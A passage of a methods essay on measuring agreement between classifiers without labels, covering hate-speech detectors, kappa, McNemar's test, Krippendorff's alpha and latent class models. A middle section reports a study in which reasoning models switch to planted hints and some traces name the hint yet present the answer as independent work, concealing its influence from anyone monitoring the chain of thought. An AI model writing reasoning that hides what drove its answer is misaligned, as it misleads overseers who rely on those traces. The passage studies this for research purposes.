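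Even the two endpoints may use different scales. OpenAI calibrates its scores to the likelihood that content matches a category, according to its *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. Perspective instead scores toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion, according to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*. The score is relative to a collection in which half the comments are toxic. Tonneau and colleagues used Perspective's separate score for attacks on identity, which is closer to hate speech.

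This problem weakens one of the study's main findings. Fasching and Lelkes report a standard deviation above 0.2 across the systems for 98 of the 125 groups. But even if each detector scored every group the same, the differences between the detectors' overall averages would produce a standard deviation of about 0.15 for each group. It is also unclear how the researchers calculated the standard deviations. The seven averages for "woke people", one of the paper's examples of strong disagreement, have a standard deviation of only about 0.18. This suggests the researchers used the scores of individual sentences, which also vary within each detector. The 98 is therefore a poor count of the groups on which the detectors disagree.

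Verdicts are easier to compare than scores. To find each detector's threshold, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its scores and verdicts:

P(flag) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bs))

Here s is the score, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The threshold is the score at which the probability of a flag is 50%, s = −a/b. Mistral's endpoint flagged everything above 0.629, and the threshold for OpenAI's endpoint appeared to be 0.40.

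These thresholds and the other reported figures limit the possible flag rates. The middle half of the OpenAI scores spans 0.747. Since no score exceeds 1, at least a quarter of the hostile sentences scored 0.253 or lower, and OpenAI's endpoint left them unflagged. The Mistral scores fall short of 1 by 0.057 on average, and every unflagged sentence falls short by at least 0.371, so at most 0.057/0.371, or about 15%, of the sentences went unflagged. The two services therefore disagreed on at least about a tenth of the hostile sentences, whatever their scores mean.

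The language models' estimated thresholds varied from group to group, which Fasching and Lelkes take as a sign of bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had thresholds of effectively zero for the worst slurs, but this may only reflect that they flagged nearly every sentence with those slurs. A precise threshold would mean little in that case, because there are hardly any unflagged sentences to determine where the fitted curve lies.

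### Slurs in positive sentences

The detectors disagreed most clearly on the control sentences. On positive sentences without slurs, most detectors averaged below 0.02, while Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, while OpenAI's endpoint gave them 0.02 and 0.03. Either response is defensible, since praise for the Klan contains no explicit attack on anyone, but many moderators would want to review it.

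When the researchers put slurs, chiefly against Black people, into positive sentences, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998 and those of OpenAI's endpoint from 0.018 to 0.142. Different scales can hardly explain this gap, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't change the order of the scores, and the two detectors ranked the sentences differently. Claude scored the positive sentences with slurs above openly hostile sentences about "woke people", while OpenAI's endpoint scored them below. The hostile sentences averaged 0.538 with Claude and 0.417 with OpenAI's endpoint. Claude seems to have given more weight to the slur, and OpenAI's endpoint to the friendly sentence around it.

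Both approaches can go wrong with real speech, because some communities use slurs about themselves with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. About half the posts came from Twitter, and at least five members of the affected community had labelled each post. Chance-corrected agreement with the majority label ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 means no better than chance. The detectors did worst on a slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

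These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted each system's output. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every post with a reclaimed slur, but its developers designed it for conversations with chatbots. Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" flag as a verdict that the slur was derogatory. They also describe written explanations from OpenAI's moderation model, but OpenAI's interface reference, *Moderations*, lists only categories, scores and a flag in the model's response. The results for that system therefore need caution.

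### Limits of the templates

A template determines how a sentence is built but not its correct label. "All Nazis are evil" and "Some men are violent" both belong to the hostile set, but few people would call either one hate speech. Organisers can keep such sentences in a comparison without marking any detector's answer right or wrong. Fasching and Lelkes sometimes call a difference between detectors a failure to protect a group, which requires deciding which groups deserve protection.

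The size of the set can also mislead. All 958,500 hostile sentences use the same 54 phrases, and all but 13,500 of them have one of the 70 added endings. Adding more combinations makes the averages for these phrases very precise, but it doesn't show how the detectors would respond to other phrases. The sentences also lack a speaker, a conversation and irony, so two detectors that disagree on a fifth of them could disagree much more or much less often on a real platform.

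OpenAI's detector may have had an advantage. The company's *omni moderation information for developers* describes training sentences with a blank for the subject. A demographic term in the blank made the sentence hateful, and a random object such as "black blanket" made it safe. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples of this kind clearly improved an earlier version of the model. The detector may therefore handle template sentences better than ordinary posts, but Fasching and Lelkes's comparison can't test this because it includes no real posts.

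These objections do not undermine the findings that the systems disagree over slurs in positive sentences and that the two moderation endpoints often classify identical text in opposite ways. The evidence that a group's name affects the output of OpenAI's endpoint is also strong for these templates. The ranking of the seven systems by average score is of very little use to a buyer, and the study cannot show how many posts a platform would treat differently if it changed its supplier.

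### Detectors that change or disappear

Nobody can now repeat the study exactly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 28 October 2025 as the retirement date of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will run until 31 December 2026 and that users will get no help moving to another tool. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text, so researchers can still compare new detectors with it on those items after it closes.

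Mistral and OpenAI still offer their moderation endpoints, but Mistral has deprecated its 2024 model in favour of one with different categories. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* expressly includes slurs in its description of the new hate category, while the summary for the old model did not mention them. OpenAI users can still request the moderation model dated 26 September 2024 by name. The evidence on two of the language models is weaker. A third-party guide, *Mistral Model Migration*, lists a newer model as the replacement for the version of Mistral Large in the study. A user's list on OpenAI's developer forum, under *Deprecation notice*, still includes GPT-4o.

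Comparisons published in 2026 lag behind the current detectors. Chance and Chang tested mostly systems from 2024, and the newest model in the study by Tonneau and colleagues is GPT-5.1. Their results are therefore better evidence that the choice of detector matters than of which detector is best today.

A detector can also change while its name stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored a collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective, which Jigsaw had retrained without fixed version numbers. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also reordered a public ranking of 37 language models. Comparing an old model's published score with a new model's fresh one would have mixed the change in Perspective with the difference between the models.

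### Rules for the run

Organisers can prevent much of this confusion by fixing the exact version of each detector, its prompt and its settings before the run. Fasching and Lelkes requested OpenAI's model under the name "latest", which can point to a different version later. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) recommends publishing the date of scoring with the texts and scores. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, it recommends a control set that the organisers rescore each time, because a change in those scores shows that the detector has changed.

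Fixed settings do not always make a run repeatable. Fasching and Lelkes set the temperature, which controls how much a language model's answers vary, to zero wherever they could, but Anthropic's newer models accept only the default. Organisers can submit each sentence to such models several times and report how often the verdict changes.

The organisers should also keep the design labels (hostile, positive or neutral) from the detectors and from the groups that run them. File names, item numbers and the order of the items can all give labels away. If a language model has just processed fifty hostile sentences in one conversation, they are a strong hint about the next one. Sending each sentence separately and in random order avoids this. The groups should choose their thresholds, and decide which output counts as a flag, before they see the labels. Human reviewers also need to be shielded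 from hints, which is why Liu and colleagues hid the models' votes from their two experts.

Refusals need their own category. Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences that contained slurs, so its average for those sentences covers only the ones it answered. Suppose a detector answers 60 of 100 sentences and flags 45 of them. Its flag rate is 75% if the organisers drop the refusals, 45% if they count them as unflagged, and 85% if they count them as flagged. All three rates are worth publishing, along with the number of refusals for each group. A platform using the detector has to decide whether to publish posts it refuses to rate, and that decision could affect more posts containing slurs than the choice between two detectors.

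## Measuring how far detectors agree

Once every detector has processed the same items, the organisers have to convert the scores, ratings and verdicts to a common form to count agreements. This conversion can change the amount of agreement before anyone chooses a statistic.

### Scores, ratings and verdicts

Suppose two detectors give ten comments the invented scores below, and both have a threshold of 0.5.

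| Comment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Detector B | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

At their own thresholds, A flags comments 1 to 5 and B flags only 1 and 2, so they agree on seven of the ten comments. A platform that wants to replace A with B and keep the default settings needs this figure, because three in ten verdicts would change.

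Organisers can also adjust the thresholds until both detectors have the same flag rate. If each flags two of the ten comments, they flag the same two and agree on all ten. If each flags five, they agree on eight, because A flags comment 5 and B flags comment 6 instead. This comparison suits moderators who can read a fixed number of comments a day and want to know whether both detectors would send them the same ones. Pontius (2000) made a similar distinction for maps, which can differ in how much of a category they show or in where they show it. But reporting only matched figures leaves out the difference in thresholds, which users would notice.

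A rank correlation needs no thresholds at all. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Every comment in the table is one place out, so Σd² is 10 and ρ is 1 − 60/990 = 0.94. The two detectors order the comments almost identically although they disagree on three verdicts. The correlation also counts the order of comments that neither detector would ever flag. If 99% of a collection is harmless, ρ mostly describes how the detectors rank harmless comments.

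Coarse ratings limit the flag rates a detector can have. If a language model rates 25% of comments at 8 or higher and 40% at 7 or higher, no threshold gives it a flag rate of 30%. Converting ratings to yes or no can also exaggerate small differences. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), all the disagreements about how accessible a model was were between levels 2 and 3. Weighted kappa (a statistic explained below), which here penalises disagreements by the square of the distance between ratings, was 0.91. A threshold between levels 2 and 3 would have turned all of these disagreements into opposite verdicts.

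Detectors that return only yes or no leave no choice, because they have no scores to rank and no threshold to move.

### Three detectors on 10,276 reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and developers hope to monitor the models by reading it. This works only if the text reveals what influenced the answer, a property called faithfulness. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined how much measurements of faithfulness depend on the detector.

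Twelve models with publicly available weights answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without help and then with planted hints toward a wrong answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a companion paper on the same data, gives the wording of the hints. In a "sycophancy" hint, the model is told that a Stanford professor favours the answer, and in a "grader" hint, that the automated grading system expects it. The 10,276 items are the reasoning traces in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The detectors classified each trace by whether it acknowledged the hint.

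The simplest detector searches each trace for 38 text patterns, such as a mention of what the professor suggested. A second detector, the pipeline, accepts every trace that matches a pattern and passes the rest to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The third detector, Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from May 2025, judged every trace. The patterns alone accepted 74.4% of traces, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. Nobody labelled the traces by hand, so there is no reference standard for deciding which rate is closest to the truth.

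The pattern detector adds little to the comparison. The pipeline accepts every trace that the pattern detector accepts, so the two agree by construction on about 92% of traces. The pattern detector's published figures also conflict. Its rates average 74.4% across the twelve models but about 82% across the five types of hint, a difference of more than 750 traces. The calculations below use only the pipeline and Sonnet figures, which are consistent across both breakdowns. Both papers are preprints by a single author, so the companion paper is not an independent check.

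### Raw agreement, kappa and McNemar's test

Any two yes-or-no detectors divide the items into four groups. The table gives the counts for the pipeline and Sonnet, with the three statistics that Young reports.

| Hint | Both yes | Only pipeline yes | Only Sonnet yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Kappa | McNemar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (a professor's opinion) | 1,095 | 883 | 2 | 54 | 56.5% | 0.06 | 877.0 |
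| Consistency (the model's supposed earlier answer) | 179 | 267 | 52 | 152 | 50.9% | 0.11 | 144.9 |
| Metadata (an answer key in hidden tags) | 773 | 151 | 297 | 310 | 70.7% | 0.36 | 47.6 |
| Grader (the answer the grading system expects) | 1,968 | 313 | 230 | 318 | 80.8% | 0.42 | 12.7 |
| Unethical (an answer from unauthorised access) | 2,424 | 432 | 141 | 235 | 82.3% | 0.35 | 147.8 |

Call the four counts a, b, c and d, in the order of the table, and their total n. Raw agreement is the share of items with matching verdicts:

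p_o = (a + d) / n

For the sycophancy hints, this is (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 56.5%. Some of that agreement would occur even if the detectors ignored the content of the traces. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement, which it calculates from the two flag rates f₁ and f₂:

p_e = f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The pipeline returned yes for 97.2% of the sycophancy traces and Sonnet for 53.9%. Two detectors that returned yes at these rates regardless of the text would agree on 53.7% of traces. The observed agreement was 56.5%, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06, where 1 is full agreement. Kappa for the grader hints is 0.42.

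McNemar's test looks only at the items on which the detectors disagree and checks whether the disagreements lean in one direction:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If the two underlying flag rates were equal, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in about 5% of samples. For the sycophancy hints, it is (883 − 2)² / 885 = 877, because only the pipeline returned yes in 883 of the 885 disagreements.

A high McNemar value shows that the detectors' flag rates differ, but a low value does not show that the detectors agree. If the 885 disagreements had split almost evenly in each direction, the statistic would be close to zero and raw agreement would still be 56.5%. Large samples also make small differences significant. For the grader hints, the yes rates differ by only 2.9 percentage points. The test assumes that items are independent, but these traces come from twelve models that answered the same 498 questions.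 If that overlap made the true variance 3.3 times as large as the test assumes, the grader result would no longer be significant. The sycophancy result would remain significant after almost any such correction.

### How many, or which ones

The two detectors appear to have reacted to similar things in the text, despite the low kappa for the sycophancy hints. Sonnet accepted 1,097 traces, and the pipeline rejected only two of them. If their decisions had been unrelated, Sonnet would have accepted about 30 of the 56 traces that the pipeline rejected.

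*Not All the Same* (2024), a study of how people and algorithms judge similarity in video games, reports each kappa with the highest value that the two flag rates allow. For the sycophancy hints, the kappa of 0.060 is close to its maximum of 0.064. For the grader hints, kappa is less than half its maximum of 0.91.

*Death to Kappa* (Pontius and Millones, 2011) recommends replacing kappa with two simpler numbers. With two classes, quantity disagreement is |b − c| / n, the difference between the flag rates, and allocation disagreement is twice the smaller of b and c, divided by n. They add up to the total disagreement. The sycophancy hints have a quantity disagreement of 43.3% and an allocation disagreement of 0.2%, and the grader hints have 2.9% and 16.3%.

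For the grader hints, the two detectors give similar overall rates but opposite results on 543 of the 2,829 traces, about one in five. Young's claim that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints is therefore true only of the overall rate. Either detector could be used to estimate how often models acknowledge such hints, but the two would produce quite different lists of the traces in which a model hides one.

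### When nearly every item falls in one class

The unethical hints have a higher raw agreement than the grader hints but a lower kappa. Both detectors return yes more often for the unethical hints, so the agreement expected by chance is 73%, compared with 67% for the grader hints. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a more extreme example, in which two raters agree on 85 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.70 if they agree on 40 yes and 45 no verdicts, but 0.32 if they agree on 80 yes and 5 no.

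The rarity of hate speech produces the same effect. Take two detectors with the sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95% from the first section, and suppose that their mistakes are unrelated. Kappa is then

κ = π(1 − π)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / (f(1 − f))

where π is the prevalence and f the flag rate that both detectors share. As hateful items become rarer, π approaches zero while f stays close to 5%, because the false alarms remain.

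| Prevalence | Flag rate | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.5% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 88% | 0.46 |
| 0.29% | 5.2% | 90% | 0.03 |

The detectors are the same in every row. The last row uses the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues found on Twitter. Raw agreement is highest in that row, but kappa is close to zero.

The low kappa in the last row is informative, although many statisticians call the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox and treat it as a fault of kappa. Out of 10,000 tweets, each detector flags about 522, but the two have only about 43 flagged tweets in common. Raw agreement is high because both leave thousands of harmless tweets unflagged, which is easy to do.

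In other cases a low kappa means almost nothing, because nearly all the scores are the same. The raters in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute, yet kappa was 0.00. The raters may have been excellent, but kappa can't measure that when the models hardly differ. The paper also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed about all 14. If every score is identical, kappa is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero. Imbalance can also be only part of the reason for a low kappa. *A Dual-Track Curation-and-Classification Framework for Resolving Ground-Truth Label Noise* (2026), which maps wheat from satellite images, reports a kappa of 0.19 with 68% agreement. It attributes the low value partly to the dominance of one class and partly to misclassification.

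Some researchers therefore prefer a different coefficient. Gwet's AC1 uses kappa's formula but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two flag rates. For the two hate speech detectors in the last row, AC1 is 0.89. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, partly because it stays close to raw agreement when one class dominates. It is 0.90 for the same detectors. Coefficients that stay close to raw agreement also have its weakness. Both values would reassure a buyer, even though the two detectors share only 8% of their flags.

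### What to report beside kappa

The four counts matter most, because readers can calculate every other statistic from them. Positive and negative agreement are also useful, since they keep the rare class apart from the common one:

positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

negative agreement = 2d / (2d + b + c)

For the hate speech detectors at 0.29% prevalence, positive agreement is 8% and negative agreement is 95%. For the sycophancy hints, positive agreement is 71% and negative agreement is 11%, so when one detector returns no, the other seldom does. The detectors therefore don't give a reliable list of traces that conceal the professor's influence.

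Verbal labels for kappa are less helpful. Young uses a common scale on which 0.06 is "slight" agreement and 0.42 is "moderate". Foody, in *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient*, shows that kappa can be anything from −0.026 to 0.900 when raw agreement is 95%, a range that covers every label on that scale. Foody argues for abandoning kappa when checking maps against the ground, because a map label is right or wrong however it was produced. That argument does not apply to detectors without a reference standard, which are close to the two independent raters that kappa assumes. The objection to the labels applies in both settings.

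Kappas from different sets of items are not comparable. *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data* compared hospitals' administrative records with patients' charts in two samples. Heart attacks were present in about 8% of the first sample and 30% of the second, and kappa was higher in the second. Adding hateful comments to a test set to save labelling work can raise kappa in the same way, without any change in the detectors.

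Many researchers still don't follow this advice. *A Call to Interpret Disagreement Components during Classification Assessment* (Pontius, Francis and Millones, 2025) reviewed 200 articles that cite *Death to Kappa* and found that only a quarter both avoided kappa and reported the two kinds of disagreement.

### More than two detectors

Krippendorff's alpha summarises the agreement of any number of detectors and allows for missing verdicts:

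α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For yes-or-no verdicts, D_o is the share of pairs of verdicts on the same item that disagree, averaged across items with each item weighted by its number of verdicts. D_e is the share of disagreeing pairs among all the verdicts, regardless of item.

Suppose three detectors judge five comments. All three flag the first comment, two flag the second, one flags the third and none flags the fourth. On the fifth, two raise no flag and one refuses to answer. This gives 14 verdicts, 6 of which are flags. On the second and third comments, two of the three pairs of verdicts disagree, so the observed disagreement, D_o, is (3 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/3) / 14 = 0.29. The 14 verdicts form 91 pairs, of which 6 × 8 = 48 disagree, so the expected disagreement, D_e, is 0.53 and alpha is 0.46.

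The calculation leaves out refusals and other missing ratings. This is convenient when some detectors cover only part of the data, as with the regional detectors of atmospheric rivers. But it can overstate agreement for language models that refuse to rate the most difficult sentences, because any disagreements they might have had on those sentences are not counted.

Kappa calculates chance agreement from each detector's own flag rate, while alpha pools the verdicts of all the detectors and so counts a difference in flag rates fully as disagreement. For the sycophancy hints, kappa is 0.06 and alpha is −0.18. Alpha is the better choice if users expect the detectors to be interchangeable without adjustment. Alpha also falls when one class dominates, because it uses pooled flag rates. *Measuring agreement among several raters* reports the same problem for all measures of kappa's type and advises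 checking the value for each category separately.

A single agreement score for a whole group can hide which detectors agree with each other. If four of five detectors derive from the same model, alpha may be high even though the fifth disagrees with all of them. A table of kappas for every pair would show this, as would recalculating alpha with each detector left out in turn. If someone calculated alpha for Young's three detectors, the overlap between the pipeline and the pattern detector inside it would raise the result.

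### Mention and reliance

Young attributes the disagreement to two meanings of "acknowledge". In a typical sycophancy case, the model writes that the professor suggested answer B, works through the chemistry and states that it also arrives at B. The text patterns match the mention of the professor, so the pipeline counts the trace as an acknowledgment. Sonnet was instructed to judge whether the answer depended on the hint, and it does not count the trace because the reasoning looks independent. Young considers both readings defensible.

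The choice between them matters to anyone who monitors models. In all of these traces the model had changed its answer to match the hint, so any claim that it reached the answer independently is suspect. The mention is enough for someone who only needs a warning that a hint was present, but a trace that names the professor and then denies his influence may mislead someone who wants the real reason for the answer.

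This explanation fits the sycophancy counts well. If a trace has to mention a hint before it can rely on it, the pipeline should accept nearly every trace that Sonnet accepts, and it does. But the evidence is limited to the counts and a few examples, and Young does not report how many of the 883 disputed traces follow the pattern. The counts would also look similar if Sonnet often overlooked real reliance on the professor.

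The explanation also fails for 722 traces, spread over all five types of hint, that Sonnet accepted and the pipeline rejected. None of them matched a text pattern, so they went to the pipeline's three language models. According to *Lie to Me*, these models received the same question about dependence as Sonnet, but they answered it differently. In one example, the model that wrote the trace chose the answer that seemed "most consistent with the expected format", which Sonnet took as a reference to the hidden answer key. Part of the cause may be that the pipeline's models received at most 4,000 characters of each trace and could have missed a later acknowledgement.

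### Rankings that change with the detector

Young found that a strict detector does not always lower every model's rate by the same amount, so changing the detector can change how models compare. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the twelve models with the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third, as its rate rises from 71.9% to 81.0%.

The type of hint explains much of Qwen's fall. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's traces with grader hints but only 24.2% of those with sycophancy hints. In most of the sycophancy cases, Qwen apparently mentions the professor and then presents the answer as its own work.

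Over all twelve models, the rank correlation between the two detectors is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. In one paper, Young stresses the reversals, while *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable. Both descriptions have some basis, since most of the disagreement comes from two models. Qwen and OLMo-3.1-32B each move six places and account for 72 of the 94 points in the sum of squared rank differences. The correlation for the other ten models is 0.93.

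Ranks can also exaggerate small differences. With the pipeline, DeepSeek-R1 is one place ahead of GPT-OSS-120B, but their rates are 94.8% and 94.7%. With Sonnet, GPT-OSS-120B leads by ten percentage points. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledges hints most often by the pipeline's figures, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale does by Sonnet's. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale is also second with the pipeline, only 1.3 points behind Qwen3.5-27B, so someone who wants the model with the highest rate would lose little by choosing it under either definition.

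## Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Counts of how often detectors agree and disagree put bounds on their accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answers. Some of these bounds follow from logic alone. Precise estimates need an assumption about how detectors make mistakes, and that assumption is usually false for language models.

### What disagreement proves

The argument about 60 disputed comments in the first section holds for any two detectors, as long as every item has one true label, yes or no. If they disagree on a share d of the items and are wrong together on a share w, their error rates e₁ and e₂ satisfy

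e₁ + e₂ = d + 2w

Since w cannot be negative, the two error rates sum to at least d, so at least one detector is wrong on d/2 of the items or more. Young's pipeline and Sonnet disagreed on 43.5% of the sycophancy traces. If there is one right answer to whether a trace acknowledges the professor's opinion, at least one of them misclassified more than a fifth of those traces.

The two detectors' error rates can differ by at most d, the share of items on which they disagree. If a new detector agrees with a well-tested one on 98% of items, its error rate is within two percentage points of that detector's. Without a well-tested detector, agreement doesn't show how accurate either one is, because w, the share of items on which both are wrong, can be anything from zero to the whole share on which they agree. Two detectors that agree on every item may both be always right or always wrong, and a third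 that agrees with them doesn't change this.

### Which error rates fit the counts

*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a general procedure that lists every combination of an answer key and error counts, then removes those that contradict the observed verdicts.

When one detector checks ten comments, there are 286 possible combinations of three counts: hateful comments, correct flags, and comments correctly left unflagged. If the detector flags four comments, between zero and four of the flags are correct (five possibilities), and between zero and six of the unflagged comments are hateful (seven possibilities). That leaves 5 × 7 = 35 combinations, including one in which the detector classifies all ten comments correctly and one in which it classifies all ten incorrectly.

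A second detector can rule out more possibilities, because the same answer key has to fit both. Suppose one detector flags 20 of 100 comments, another flags 60, and a buyer requires at least 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity from each. The first detector can reach 80% sensitivity only if at most 25 comments are hateful. The second can reach 80% specificity only if at least 50 are hateful. No answer key meets both conditions, so at least one detector fails the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel proposes an automatic alarm for such cases that needs no labels or knowledge of the subject.

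The paper's example comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges compare two answers, A and B, from language models and may declare a tie. On 25 comparisons, the benchmark's authors chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm sounds for any required accuracy above 46% on every label. That figure looks too low. If the answer key had 6 As, 15 Bs and 4 ties, the benchmark's authors could be right on 5 As, 10 Bs and 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 As, 15 Bs and 3 ties. Both would then be right at least two thirds of the time on every label, so these totals justify an alarm only for requirements above 67%.

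Even the corrected limit is higher than GPT-4's accuracy on ties, which was only about 14% when measured against the votes of other human experts. The alarm also cannot show which grader is wrong, and it misses many errors if it uses only totals. If two detectors each flag 50 of 100 comments, their totals are consistent with both being perfect, even if they never flag the same comment. Comparing their verdicts item by item reveals the disagreement, and the d/2 rule then applies.

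Corrada-Emmanuel suggests applying the same test to human experts. The experts behind MT-Bench agree with one another about 80% of the time. If each comparison has a right answer, two experts who disagree on 20% of comparisons cannot both have an error rate below 10%. Corrada-Emmanuel wants researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts to publish the accuracy that is possible given those disagreements. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) proposes using the same logic to check an answer key that someone suspects is wrong.

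### Three detectors with unrelated errors

A latent class model replaces these ranges with single estimates by assuming conditional independence. This means that when one detector misses a truly hateful comment, the chance that another misses it is assumed to stay the same. The same assumption applies to false alarms on harmless comments.

Two detectors produce four patterns of verdicts on a comment. The shares of the four patterns sum to 1, so they provide three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the prevalence and each detector's sensitivity and specificity. Three detectors are just enough, because they produce eight patterns and therefore seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Four detectors provide fifteen numbers for nine unknowns, and the surplus can serve as a partial check on the model.

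The solution for three detectors uses covariances. If f₁ and f₂ are the flag rates of two detectors and f₁₂ is the share of comments that both flag, their covariance is f₁₂ − f₁f₂, where f₁f₂ is the share both would flag if their verdicts were unrelated. Let J be a detector's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, which equals its flag rate on hateful comments minus its flag rate on harmless ones. A useless detector has a J of zero.

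Let D be 1 for a hateful comment and 0 for a harmless one. A detector's average verdict is then its false alarm rate plus J × D. Within each class the detectors' errors are unrelated, so only the difference between the classes can make their verdicts vary together. The variance of D is π(1 − π), where π is the prevalence, which gives

covariance(i, j) = π(1 − π) × Jᵢ × Jⱼ

Take three invented detectors and a prevalence of 30%.

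| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0.80 | 34% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 0.70 | 31% |
| C | 70% | 95% | 0.65 | 24.5% |

With π(1 − π) = 0.21, the covariances are 0.1176 for A and B, 0.1092 for A and C, and 0.09555 for B and C. An organiser without labels sees only the covariances and the flag rates. Multiplying the two covariances that involve A and dividing by the third removes the J values of B and C:

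π(1 − π) × J_A² = 0.1176 × 0.1092 / 0.09555 = 0.1344

Dividing by 0.21 gives 0.64, so J for A is 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.70 for B and 0.65 for C.

The organiser does not know the 0.21 either, but can work it out from the comments that all three detectors flag. Let T be the three-way counterpart of a covariance, the average product of the three verdicts after subtracting each detector's flag rate. Here T is 0.0306. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the three covariances gives V = 0.873, and

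π(1 − π) = 1 / (4 + V²) = 0.21

This has two solutions, 30% and 70%. The model fits equally well with the two classes swapped, so the organiser has to assume that the detectors do better than chance, which leaves 30%. Sensitivity is then the flag rate plus (1 − π) × J, or 0.34 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 90% for A. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived equivalent formulas to show how the raw counts determine the estimates.

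### Two tests in two populations, and many raters

Researchers with only two tests can use a second population instead of a third test. In Hui and Walter's *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (1980), each population provides three independent numbers, for a total of six. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two prevalences and four error rates. The method requires the prevalences to differ between the populations.

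Hui and Walter applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The data covered 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. They estimated a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. Among patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, the miss rates were 3.0% for the Mantoux test and 3.3% for the Tine test.

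That is good agreement, but the confirmed patients came from the same earlier study as the sanatorium data, and the comparison doesn't measure false alarms. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but the assumption is less convincing for their two skin tests.

A comparison of hate speech detectors could use comments from two websites as the two populations. The prevalences would probably differ, but so might the error rates. A detector that recognises open insults but misses irony has a lower sensitivity on a website where irony is more common, and the method would turn part of that difference into an error in the estimated prevalence.

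In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) extended the approach to many observers and more than two categories. They wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when the true response is unavailable. Their algorithm starts from provisional labels, such as the majority vote. It estimates the prevalence and each rater's error rates as if those labels were right, then uses these estimates to calculate new probabilities for the labels. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

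In the example with detectors A, B and C, suppose that A and B flag a comment and C does not. With the error rates from the table, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the comment is hateful:

0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.91

In the next round, the comment counts as 0.91 of a hateful comment and 0.09 of a harmless one, so C is assigned 0.91 of a miss. A detector that often disagrees with all the others therefore gets higher estimated error rates, and its verdicts affect later labels less.

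### Shared errors make detectors look accurate

Now suppose that A and B tend to fail on the same comments, perhaps because both learned from the same training data. Their individual error rates stay the same, but they are both wrong on 4.3% of comments instead of the 1.3% that unrelated errors would produce. This raises their covariance by 0.03, from 0.1176 to 0.1476. If the organiser keeps the prevalence at 30% and applies the same formulas, the estimates change as follows.

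| Detector | True J | Estimated J |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.58 |

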